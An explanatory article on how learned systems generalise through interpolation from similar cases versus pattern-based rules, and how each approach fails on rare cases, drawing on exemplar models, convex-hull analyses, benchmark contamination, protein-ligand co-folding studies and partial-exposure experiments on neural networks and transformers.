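# Interpolation from similar cases and pattern-based generalisation in learned systems, and how each fails on rare cases

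## Two ways to handle a case not seen before

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules someone has written down. To build one that tells harmless moles from melanomas, engineers collect many photographs with the right diagnosis attached, and a procedure called training adjusts the program until its answers agree with most of those diagnoses. The program is only useful if it then does well on new photographs. Psychologists and engineers call this step from old cases to new ones generalisation, and there are two broad ways to do it.

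Interpolation from similar cases ("interpolation" for short) predicts the answer for a new case from the answers to the stored or learned cases it most resembles. Pattern-based generalisation applies a regularity abstracted from many cases, which need not resemble the new one. A doctor who thinks "this looks like the woman I saw in March" is interpolating, while one who thinks "potassium this high can stop the heart" is applying a general pattern.

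Interpolation and pattern-based generalisation usually agree on common cases, because a common case has many close precedents that also follow the pattern. They diverge on rare cases. A good score on common cases is therefore weak evidence of which strategy produced it or how the system will handle rare cases.

### What training does

Most current learned systems are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting these weights when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Programmers don't choose these features. The network normally keeps no separate record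 of its past cases, so a "stored case" is the trace that one example left on the weights, mixed with the traces of all the others.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The model produces whole answers by repeating this step.

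Developers train such a model in two stages, both of which change its weights. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more selective set, such as a large collection of radiological images. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes another common kind of fine-tuning, in which people rank the model's answers and the rankings guide the training.

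A language model's context is the text it is processing while it answers: the question, any documents that came with it, and the answer so far. Each model has a context length, which *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The model can draw on a precedent from its training or on one included in the question.

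The training distribution is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. A case is out-of-distribution if that mix would hardly ever or never produce it. To check generalisation, developers test the system on held-out cases, which they kept out of training. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, point out that this test has an easy version, where the held-out cases come from the training distribution, and a hard version, where they come from a different one, as when a model trained on one hospital's medical images has to read another hospital's. Machine-learning systems generally do much worse on the hard version, and even small changes in the data can cause a large drop in performance. The easy version is a weak test for rare cases, because a random sample from the training distribution consists almost entirely of common ones.

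### Interpolation: neighbours and exemplars

The simplest form of interpolation is nearest-neighbour prediction, which the statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges devised in 1951. The system stores every training case with its answer and never summarises the data. For a new case, it measures the distance to each stored case and returns the answer of the closest. A common variant finds the few closest cases, say five, and returns their most common answer, or the average if the answers are numbers. The predictions depend largely on how distance is measured.

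Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of stored cases grows without limit, copying the answer from the single nearest case is wrong at most twice as often as the best possible method. The proof relies on the nearest stored case coming ever closer to the new one. This happens quickly for common kinds of case, but for a rare kind, the nearest stored case can still be far from the new one even in a very large data set. The theorem concerns average error in the limit, so it does not guarantee accuracy on these rare cases.

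Psychologists developed a graded version while studying how people sort things into categories. One theory had been that people form an average member of each category, a prototype, and compare new things with it. Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people compare new things with remembered individual cases, or exemplars. Medin and Smith (1981), in *Strategies and Classification Learning*, give the example of someone who classes an animal as a rodent because it resembles a rabbit, and who believes that rabbits are rodents. (They are not, so here the mistake in the old case passes straight on to the new one.)

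Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 to features that vary by degree. It has two steps. The first turns distance into similarity:

similarity = exp(−c · d)

Here d is the distance between the new case and a stored one. When features are simply present or absent, d can be the number of features on which the two cases differ. The constant c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The second step turns similarities into a probability for each answer:

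probability of an answer = (summed similarity to the stored cases with that answer) ÷ (summed similarity to all stored cases)

A case that occurred ten times in training counts ten times in both sums.

With c = 1, similarity is 1 for a perfect match, 0.368 for one mismatch, 0.135 for two and 0.050 for three. Each further mismatch multiplies the similarity by the same fraction, so close precedents count for much more than distant ones. A near match plus a poor match therefore counts for more than two middling matches, which Medin and Schaffer's experiments confirmed. One stored case with one mismatch and another with three contribute a total of 0.418, compared with 0.271 for two stored cases that each have two mismatches.

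The exemplar model can also produce what looks like abstraction. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, reanalysed a 1977 experiment in which people learned to assign descriptions of persons to two clubs. They were then most confident about the purest members of each club, which the training had never included. The exemplar formula, with a single adjustable number (equivalent to c = 2.12), ranked the test items almost exactly as the participants' confidence did (a rank correlation of 0.95). It rates the pure members highly because they are similar to many stored cases. Other psychologists had taken the participants' confidence as a sign that they had stored something more abstract than the individual descriptions, but a correct answer to an unseen case, even a confident one, does not show that a system has found a pattern.

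In learning theory, "interpolation" also means fitting the training data exactly, which is a different property from blending similar cases. A vote among five neighbours blends similar cases but gets a training case wrong whenever its neighbours outvote it. A system that applies the correct rule to error-free data fits every training case without using similar cases. A machine-learning paper's report that a network "interpolates" therefore doesn't establish which strategy the network uses.

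### Applying a pattern

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, describe two differences between the strategies. Suppose a new animal is large, brown and furry, has teeth and barks. A system using similarity finds the past animal that best matches this description, and calls the new one a dog if that animal was a dog. A system using rules applies a rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog". The rule's condition either holds or fails, whereas a match with a past animal is a matter of degree. The rule is also more abstract than the description of the new animal, since it leaves out size, colour and teeth, whereas the past animal is described in as much detail as the new one.

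A regularity can be a sentence of this kind, a formula, a trend, or a procedure such as long division. Whatever its form, it ignores most of what is particular about a case.

A small example shows how the two methods disagree. In this example, the true pattern is that every patient with marker M has the disease. The system has stored two patients, and a third arrives.

| Patient | Marker M | Three other features | Diagnosis |
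|---|---|---|---|
| First stored patient | present | all present | diseased |
| Second stored patient | absent | all absent | healthy |
| New patient | present | all absent | to be predicted |

The new patient differs from the diseased patient on three features and from the healthy one on M alone. With c = 1, its similarity is 0.050 to the diseased patient and 0.368 to the healthy one, so interpolation puts the probability of disease at 0.050/(0.050 + 0.368), or 12%. Nearest-neighbour prediction returns "healthy". The pattern correctly gives "diseased".

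Interpolation still fails if c is changed. The probability of disease is highest at c = 0, where every stored case counts the same, and even there it is only 50%. At Nosofsky's value of 2.12 it falls to about 1%. More data would help only if it included enough diseased patients. At c = 1, it would take eight of them at distance three to outweigh the one healthy patient at distance one.

The two stored patients do not reveal the true pattern either, because "diseased whenever the second feature is present" fits them equally well and classifies the new patient as healthy. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, observe that data always leave the answer to unseen cases undetermined. The learner's built-in preferences have to settle it. If those preferences favour a regularity that holds in the training data but is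 not the one that makes the answer correct, the system has learned a shortcut. A pattern-based system that has done this is no safer than an interpolating one.

The medical term "pattern recognition" can be confusing here, because physicians usually use it to mean that a patient reminds them of earlier patients and the diagnosis follows at once. This is a form of interpolation, since it matches the new case to remembered ones.

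### Two ends of a continuum

The exemplar formula can turn gradually into a rule. It need not weigh all features equally, and in Medin and Schaffer's model a mismatch matters more on a feature the person attends to. For the same three patients with c = 1, spreading four units of attention evenly over the four features gives the 12% probability of disease above. With two units on M and the rest shared among the other features, the two distances are equal and the probability is 50%. With two and a half on M, it is 73%. With all four on M, it is 98% and the other features no longer affect the answer, so the system is in practice applying the rule.

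Dasgupta and colleagues adopt a proposal that the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos made in 2005, that rules and overall similarity are two ends of one continuum. The fewer features a decision uses, the more rule-like it is. Older experimental work gives this some support. Medin and Smith asked 96 volunteers to sort schematic faces into two categories. They told one group to learn a rule and its exceptions, told another to form a prototype of each category, and gave the third no special strategy. The groups performed differently, but one exemplar model accounted for all three when its similarity settings could differ between groups.

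It is debatable how much this proves, because a model with adjustable settings can fit many different results. Hahn and Chater show that, without restrictions, similarity can imitate any rule if two cases are defined as similar whenever the rule gives both the same answer. They argue that such after-the-fact measures explain nothing, and that the distinction between rules and similarity is meaningful only if the system actually compares the new case with a stored rule or a stored instance. A motorist who stops at a red light because he knows the regulation is using a stored rule, whereas a planet's motion merely conforms to Newton's laws.

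Others reject the continuum. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, objects that Pothos did not show a single mechanism that handles the whole range. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, thinks the framing is wrong because a mind can use rules alone, similarity alone, or both at once.

Abstract patterns are the hardest cases for the continuum. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned which foods caused an allergic reaction. The hidden rule was that a pair of foods had the opposite effect from each food alone. When asked about a new pair whose members had each caused a reaction alone, some participants predicted a reaction, as similarity suggests, and others predicted none, as the rule requires. Reweighting the individual foods cannot produce the second answer. Adding a feature such as "reverses the effect of its parts" makes the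 formula work again, but the main difficulty is then finding that feature, and the formula does little to help with that.

Judging a system on rare cases doesn't require settling the dispute about mechanism first. On the continuum, the practical question is how much features other than the decisive one affect the answer. Experimenters can measure this by varying those features while holding the decisive one fixed.

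### Four kinds of rare case

A rare case belongs to a kind that seldom or never occurs in the training data, whatever the reason. Many domains have a long tail of such kinds, which together make up a sizeable share of all cases. Cases can be rare in quite different ways, so knowing only that a case is rare is little help in predicting what will go wrong. The marker example can illustrate four of these ways.

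| Kind of rare case | Example | Close precedent? | Does the usual pattern hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent, with close precedents | The twenty-first patient with a disease whose first twenty looked much the same | Yes | Usually |
| New combination of familiar parts | Marker M without the three features that normally accompany it | No, though each part is familiar | Yes, if the system has the right pattern |
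| Exception to a pattern | Marker M in a healthy patient, because a second gene blocks its effect | Only if the data include a similar exception | No |
| Structurally new case | A level of M ten times higher than any on record, or symptoms related in a way no earlier patient showed | No | Unknown |

The first kind is rare only in number. Interpolation can handle it if the system has retained the precedents and more common cases that look similar do not outweigh those precedents in the sum. Collecting more cases of the same kind helps directly.

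A system that relies on overall similarity does poorly, as Dasgupta and colleagues note, when it has not seen all combinations of features and must extend what it knows to the missing ones. A system that applies the same rule everywhere risks extending it to exceptions, especially in a long tail full of special cases. Making a system more rule-like may therefore improve its performance on new combinations but harm it on exceptions, and a single average over "rare cases" can hide both changes.

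Structurally new cases are the least predictable. Their parts, relations or range match nothing in the training data, so interpolation has no similar cases to work from. A learned pattern still gives an answer, but the quality of that answer depends on whether the pattern holds for the new case. People can sometimes generalise to such cases. Taylor and colleagues report experiments by Casale and others in which participants learned to sort stimuli and then met new ones from outside the range of their training. Their learning carried over when the task allowed a rule that people could put into words, but not otherwise, even though the same boundary still separated the two categories.

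It is not always obvious which kind a case belongs to, and the answer depends partly on how the case is described. The new patient in the example is a strange combination when a system records four features, but an exact repeat of a case already on file when it records only M.

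## Measuring how far a new case lies from the training data

Researchers have several ways to measure how close a new case is to the training data, and each of them misses something.

### The convex hull

Interpolating usually means filling in between known points, and extrapolating means going beyond them. If age is the only measurement and the training patients were aged 30 to 70, a patient of 50 lies within that range and a patient of 80 lies outside it. The convex hull extends this idea to many measurements. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, and a region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The hull consists of every weighted average of the training points.

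Suppose a system records only age and blood pressure and has seen three patients: one aged 30 with a pressure of 120, one aged 70 with 120, and one aged 50 with 180. On a chart, their hull is a triangle. A new patient aged 50 with a pressure of 140 is inside the triangle, because those values are the exact average of the three. A patient aged 35 with a pressure of 170 is outside, because at that age the triangle only reaches up to 135. Both of this patient's numbers are within the recorded range, so checking each measurement separately would miss the unusual combination.

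Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that new cases almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data when the data has more than about 100 dimensions. (A dimension here is one of the numbers that describe a case, such as the brightness of one pixel.) A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, including directions that combine several measurements, and each extra dimension adds more such directions. Their argument contradicts the assumption, held by many researchers, that neural networks do well because new cases mostly fall inside the hull.

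The paper states a theorem, which it credits to Bárány and Füredi (1988), for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if the number of training points is above the following threshold, and almost surely outside if it is below:

threshold = 2^(d/2) ÷ d

For d = 100 this is 2^50 ÷ 100, or about 11 trillion training points. The figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes a limit and real data do not fill a ball evenly. But even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, and the usual collections contain between 50,000 and about a million training images.

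Balestriero and colleagues also tested three of these collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). When they kept only a central patch of each image, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the patch grew, and was negligible long before the patch covered the whole image. They then replaced the pixels with the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet computes for each image, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the resulting share of test images inside the hull.

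| Image collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as handling a new case that lies outside the convex hull of the training data, and concludes that current models extrapolate nearly all the time. Since these models also perform well, extrapolation in this sense can't be a sign of poor generalisation.

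### Does the hull matter?

The main reply is that real data do not fill the space they are recorded in. Almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like a digit, and images of digits differ from one another in a few respects, such as slant and thickness. On this view, the images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and a network can interpolate along that surface. Similarly, a house on a bending road between two towns can be off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull, but anyone driving along the road from one town to the other will pass it.

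Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply. They simulated data on a single curve that winds through many dimensions, and found that the number of samples needed for a new point to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. This confirms that the hull test doesn't take the road into account, but it doesn't show that a prediction for the house is anything other than interpolation.

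Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 numbers that each network computes just before its answer. He then trained a second network to compress them into a few numbers and reconstruct the 128 from those. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the original network to classify as accurately from the reconstruction as before. In this compressed space, nearly all the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

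*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found that every CIFAR-10 test image was outside the convex hull of the training images, even in a network layer that represents each image with only 64 numbers. This result gives no evidence of such a surface, but it is compatible with Bonnasse-Gahot's because a curved eight-dimensional surface fits easily into a 64-dimensional space.

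A more serious objection is that compression can make points look as if they lie between others when they don't. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a many-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the rest, but none of eight popular methods for plotting such data in two dimensions preserved this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is easier to defend because it preserved the network's accuracy, so the information it discarded made little difference for those test images. That information could still matter for a rare case, which may be unusual in the very respect the compression discards.

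Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right, and that most predictions are outside the hull but close to interpolation along the surface. That seems fair. Balestriero and colleagues showed that hull membership is useless as a warning of rare cases, because nearly every image falls outside the hull. However, their "extrapolation" is not evidence of pattern-based generalisation, since even nearest-neighbour prediction would count as extrapolating on those images.

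The reply still supports the claim that closeness matters, although small networks and two image collections are thin evidence about large models. Even in the compressed space, the hull was a poor guide to accuracy. When Bonnasse-Gahot allowed 16 dimensions, about half of the test images fell outside the hull, and accuracy depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training image. The blood-pressure chart shows why this is plausible. A patient aged 50 with a pressure of 181 is just outside the triangle but almost identical to a stored patient. The patient with a pressure of 140 is well inside, yet differs from every stored patient by at least 20 years or 40 points of pressure.

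### Distance and density

The obvious alternative is to measure the distance from the new case to the nearest training case. Raw pixels are a bad basis for this because, as Yousefzadeh notes, moving a cat across a picture or changing the background alters many pixels even though the picture still shows a cat.

Testers therefore often measure the distance between learned representations (also called embeddings), the lists of numbers that one of the network's layers computes for each case. Bonnasse-Gahot's networks were more likely to classify an image correctly when its 128 numbers were closer to those of a training image. The link was generally stronger in the more accurate networks, although this did not hold for some distance measures in a set of networks that did poorly on CIFAR-10.

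This measure can miss an important feature, because training shapes the representation to separate the training cases and may leave out a feature that wasn't needed for that. In the example of marker M, the diseased patients might all have had the three other features as well. A network could then diagnose them all without using M, and it might place a new patient with M alone very close to the healthy patients. The measured distance would be tiny even though the diagnosis was wrong.

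Distance to the nearest case also does not reflect how many precedents there are. Estimated density does, because it measures roughly how much of the training distribution lies around the new case. A simple version divides the denominator of the exemplar formula by the number of stored cases. Suppose there are 100 stored cases and c = 1. If the new case matches one of them exactly and differs from the other 99 on three features, the result is (1 + 99 × 0.050) ÷ 100, or about 0.06. If it matches 50 exactly and differs from the other 50 on three features, the result is about 0.53, even though the distance to the nearest case is zero in both examples.

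Density can mislead when there are many dimensions. If 100 independent measurements each follow a bell curve, density is highest for a case that is exactly average on all of them, but a typical case lies about ten standard deviations from that point. The all-average case would get the best possible score, even though the training distribution would almost never produce anything like it. Density also doesn't measure how hard a case is. A case in a nearly empty region may be easy for a system that has learned the right pattern.

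### Searching the training text

A language model's training data are mostly text, so a tester who has them can search for near matches. The usual method is to look for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) measures how much of a song or book appears word for word in a large body of text. This coverage is the share of the work's words that belong to a matching run of at least a chosen length. The search starts at five words, because shorter runs often match by coincidence. If the only match for a 20-word exam question is a run of eight words, the question's coverage is 40%.

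This search misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate if it has the same content as a test item in different words. To find these duplicates, they computed embeddings for all the data used in the later training stages of the language model Olmo 3. They also trained models on semantic duplicates of test questions. Scores rose on other questions from the same test, including held-out ones, but not on related tests. Training on items that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates didn't produce this gain, so embedding similarity alone is not enough to identify the training items that help.

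*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures how far a model's output lies from its training data. It compares the meaning of the output with the whole pre-training corpus, so a paraphrase of a training text no longer counts as new.

Outsiders usually cannot search the training data of commercial models, and the substitute methods give very different results. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. A web search for overlapping text flagged 13.8% of them as probably seen in training. A fill-in test, which asked six models that are now old to restore a hidden word or a hidden wrong option, flagged 72.5% on average. The true share is unknown. The web search used only five results per question, so it must have missed many copies,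 and the fill-in test probably flagged too many questions, because a fluent model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

### New structure

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a measure that counts shared words puts them at distance zero, although they describe different events. Counting longer runs of words would detect this difference, but every measure leaves out some other relation. A distance adds up differences on a list of features, so a relation affects the total only if it is one of those features or changes one of them.

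A distance measure can also make a routine case look novel. An addition with 30-digit numbers may be far from every sum in the training data, but it is routine for a system that has learned to carry digits. No general-purpose distance reliably detects structural novelty, so the tester has to decide which relation matters and then hold out cases that differ in it.

### How small molecules bind to proteins

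Structural biologists have used these measures to plot accuracy against similarity to the nearest training case. Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on the surface of a protein. Chemists call the molecule a ligand and its position in the pocket a pose. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predict the shape of the protein and the pose of the ligand together.

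In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built Runs N' Poses, a benchmark they first released in 2025. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures that became public after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they tested. For each structure, they found the most similar one in the training data. Their similarity score multiplies the match between the two binding pockets by the overlap between the two ligand poses in shape and chemical features, so a 90% pocket match with a 50% pose overlap scores 45. They counted a prediction as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its true position and its contacts with the protein were mostly right.

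Accuracy rose with similarity to the training data for all four models. To check whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder, the team ran a conventional physics-based docking program, which fits a ligand into a pocket, and gave it the true shape of the protein. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the physics of the unfamiliar cases was not unusually difficult.

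For comparison, a nearest-neighbour method took the most similar training structure, laid the new ligand over the old one and made small local adjustments. On familiar cases its results came quite close to AlphaFold 3's, especially when only the ligand's position counted. The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour method, because choosing the most similar structure required knowing the true answer. Still, it shows that copying would achieve roughly the same high scores on familiar cases.

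Averages over a whole benchmark hide most of the drop in accuracy on cases far from the training data. Polaris' version of the *Runs N' Poses* benchmark has 2,073 test structures, of which 477 have a similarity above 80 and only 76 have a similarity of 20 or below. A model could go from getting all 76 wrong to getting all of them right and raise its average by less than four percentage points. *Pearl* (2025), a report on a newer co-folding model, gives benchmark-wide success rates of 85.2% for Pearl and 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. On a low-similarity subset, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports 28.9% for AlphaFold 3 and 21.1% for Protenix, a similar model. The two papers score success differently, so the gap between AlphaFold 3's two results is approximate, but it is far too large for scoring alone to explain.

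Developers often treat a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues show that many proteins below this threshold still share a fold, pocket and way of binding with a training protein. Even among structures with a similarity score of only 30 to 40, the average protein shared more than 60% of its sequence with its closest training case. These structures usually had a familiar pocket but a new pose. Distance to the nearest case also doesn't reflect how many similar ligands are in the training data. The successes at low similarity came mainly from ligands with more than 100 close analogues there, often bound to quite different proteins.

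Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four models on changes that are small by most measures of distance but physically drastic. In one test, they took the enzyme CDK2, which binds the molecule ATP, and replaced all 11 amino acids lining the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed nearly everything that had held the ATP in place, but left about 96% of the sequence unchanged, since CDK2 has about 300 amino acids. All four models still placed the ATP in essentially the same position. When the researchers instead filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid, the models adapted somewhat, but they still tended to place the ATP at the old site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

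In a wider test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the same pose in more than half of the cases it had originally got right, whichever way the researchers disrupted the binding pocket. A co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere and cannot output that the ligand no longer binds, so an unchanged pose in an emptied pocket is weaker evidence than one in a pocket with no room left. In the latter case, the pose makes atoms overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the model having learned the relevant physics.

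Other evidence suggests that models can succeed on cases unlike their training data. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three models on ligands of one coronavirus protein, using structures determined after the models' training data ended. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the true pose, and the study reports success even with ligands unlike those in training. Because all the ligands bind the same protein, however, the study tests new molecules much more than new pockets. Isomorphic Labs (2026) also reports that its newer drug-design system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on structures with a similarity of 20 or below. The steep fall in accuracy therefore depends on the model, and better models can reduce it.

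Similarity also predicts the average for a group much better than the result for a single case. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) measured how closely 25 predictions per structure from each of seven models agreed with one another. When similarity was low but agreement was high, 82.4% of the top-ranked predictions were correct, compared with only 30.7% when similarity was high but agreement was low. For one structure with a similarity of 90.2%, four of six models produced no correct pose.

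Broster and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned patterns that the researchers' similarity measures don't capture. Agreement among a model's predictions can also mislead, since the model can predict the same wrong pose 25 times. But agreement can be computed without knowing the true pose, which the Runs N' Poses score requires, so it is more useful for deciding when a system should decline to answer.

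### Tests that are less new than their label

The usual thresholds in the protein work classify some familiar cases as new, and materials science has the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers often test out-of-distribution performance by leaving every material that contains a certain element or has a certain crystal symmetry out of the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined more than 700 such tests. In most of them, the held-out materials lay in regions of the representation that the training data covered well, so a good score showed only that the model could interpolate. The tests on which models did badly consisted mainly of materials outside those regions. On these tests, more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

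More data may help if they are more varied. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) followed a growing database of electro-optic materials, whose optical properties change in an electric field. At four points in its growth, the researchers left out one material at a time and checked whether the model could beat a simple baseline on it. The share of materials on which the model succeeded rose from 25% to 80%, then fell to 69% as new and poorly documented materials joined the test. The number of successes tracked the number of distinct materials, not the number of records. The researchers also changed how they gathered data as the database grew, so they do not treat this as proof that variety was the cause. A controlled test would use a fixed database and vary only the number of materials the model trains on.

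## Testing whether a system relies on similar cases or on a pattern

Distance from the training data shows how unfamiliar a case is, but not how a system arrives at its answer. To test that, experimenters withhold a group of cases from training on which interpolation and the correct pattern give different answers, then see which answer the trained system gives. Four studies did this, with conflicting results. Some networks behaved like interpolators and others applied a pattern. In one study, networks that differed only in their random starting weights split between the two behaviours.

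### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta and colleagues built their test from sorting tasks in which one feature determines the answer and a second feature, the distractor, does not affect it. In their illustration, anything green is a "dax" and anything purple is a "fep", whatever its shape. The test item is a green circle, which never appears in training. The three training conditions differ in which other items the learner sees.

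| Condition | Training items | Chance of "dax" for a green circle (exemplar formula, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 50% green diamonds, 50% purple circles | 50% |
| Zero shot | 50% green diamonds, 50% purple diamonds | 73% |
| Partial exposure | 50% green diamonds, 25% purple diamonds, 25% purple circles | 59% |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the system picks up more easily. In the zero-shot condition, which is a baseline, every training item has the same shape. Both strategies favour "dax" because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with no training item.

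Partial exposure separates the two strategies. A learner with a rule about colour should not change its answer when purple circles join the training data, since the rule already classifies them correctly. For an interpolating learner, the purple circles are new close neighbours with the wrong label, and the exemplar formula's prediction drops from 73% to 59%. But if all the attention is on colour, the formula gives 88% with or without the purple circles.

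The exemplar-versus-rule score is therefore a subtraction:

score = accuracy after zero-shot training − accuracy after partial exposure

A score near 0 indicates that the system is following a rule, and a higher score means the distractor has more influence. Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the score on models whose strategy they knew, using points on a plane. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points, scored high, and it scored higher the faster its similarity fell with distance. Neural networks scored between the two.

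They then trained small text networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The distractor was the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and is equally common in both kinds. In the zero-shot condition, no training review contained the word, and the networks classified 84% of the held-out "film" reviews correctly. In the partial-exposure condition, the training data included "film" reviews of one sentiment only, and the test used those of the opposite sentiment. Accuracy fell to 30.1%, which gives a score of 0.54. Guessing would have given 50%, so relying on the word was causing the networks to make errors.

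For faces, the team used a public collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are scarce. One task was to recognise men. Networks trained on blond women, other women and men who were not blond recognised 60% of blond men as men (95% confidence interval 53–67%). When the team removed the blond women from the training data, this rose to 75% (72–78%). In the other task, recognising blond hair, removing the men who were not blond raised accuracy on blond men from 50% to 68%.

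The extra data does harm, even though its labels are correct, because every blond person in the larger training set is a woman. A network can recognise the women from their faces alone, but blond hair makes the right answer more certain for many of them, so training gives it some weight. A blond man's hair then counts as evidence that he is a woman. Without the blond women, hair colour doesn't vary with the answer, so it doesn't help the network predict it.

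The score might only measure sensitivity to correlation, since partial exposure creates a correlation of 0.58 between the distractor and the answer. To test this, the team trained face networks on a different mix with the same correlation. They found almost no drop and concluded that the score measures something else. However, this mix also included cases of the held-out combination, which would help a network whatever its strategy, so the control is weaker than it looks.

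A high score also doesn't prove that a network compares new cases with old ones. The rule "green things are daxes unless they are circles" fits the partial-exposure data perfectly and gets the green circle wrong. The score measures how much the distractor affects the answer, which is what matters to someone worried about how a system classifies blond men.

A low score can also mislead, because a system that guesses in both conditions scores zero. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore excluded networks that did badly on cases like those in training. For reviews, the cutoff was 80% accuracy. A network that used only the word "film" would have reached 75% in the partial-exposure condition, so the networks that passed must have learned something about sentiment, though the word still influenced them.

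### The same test on transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks that can draw on other tokens in the context when processing each token, through a mechanism called attention. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used partial exposure to test whether transformers treat a precedent in their weights differently from one in their context.

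They trained 12-layer transformers on artificial items with two features, each a list of 32 numbers. The network read 12 labelled items and then labelled a thirteenth. To test how it used information stored in its weights, they kept the label for each kind of item fixed throughout training and made the 12 examples irrelevant. To test how it used information in context, they assigned labels at random in every sequence, so the network could answer only from the examples. In this second kind of training, the examples always included at least one item of the same kind as the thirteenth, so either strategy would have worked.

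When the information was in the weights, the networks followed the rule in all ten runs, where each run was a complete training from its own random starting weights. When the information was in context, they chose about equally between the two labels that similarity supports. The team had included a third label as a check, which the networks would have chosen just as often if they had been guessing at random.

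This preference depends on the training data. Chan and colleagues trained another set of transformers on sequences in which the correct answer always required the rule, and these networks followed the rule in new sequences too. Because the training sequences had the same format as the test, the result shows that developers can teach transformers to use a rule from context, but not that transformers would learn to do so without such training.

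Chan and colleagues also tested language models that had learned from ordinary text. In the prompt, a red triangle was labelled "hib", a blue square "fep" and a red square "hib", with each statement repeated six times in shuffled order. The model then had to name a blue triangle. Colour predicts the name, so the rule gives "fep". In a control prompt without the red squares, colour and shape were equally predictive, and the model's answers showed a bias towards colour. The team measured rule use as the increase in "fep" answers over this control. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion was less so, and one with 1 billion hardly differed from pure interpolation.

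Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language encourages models to use rules because it is full of regular combinations, and that only large models learn this regularity. Their evidence for the role of size comes only from language models, since enlarging the transformers trained on artificial items had no such effect. They couldn't test the language models' weights because that would have required controlling the training data.

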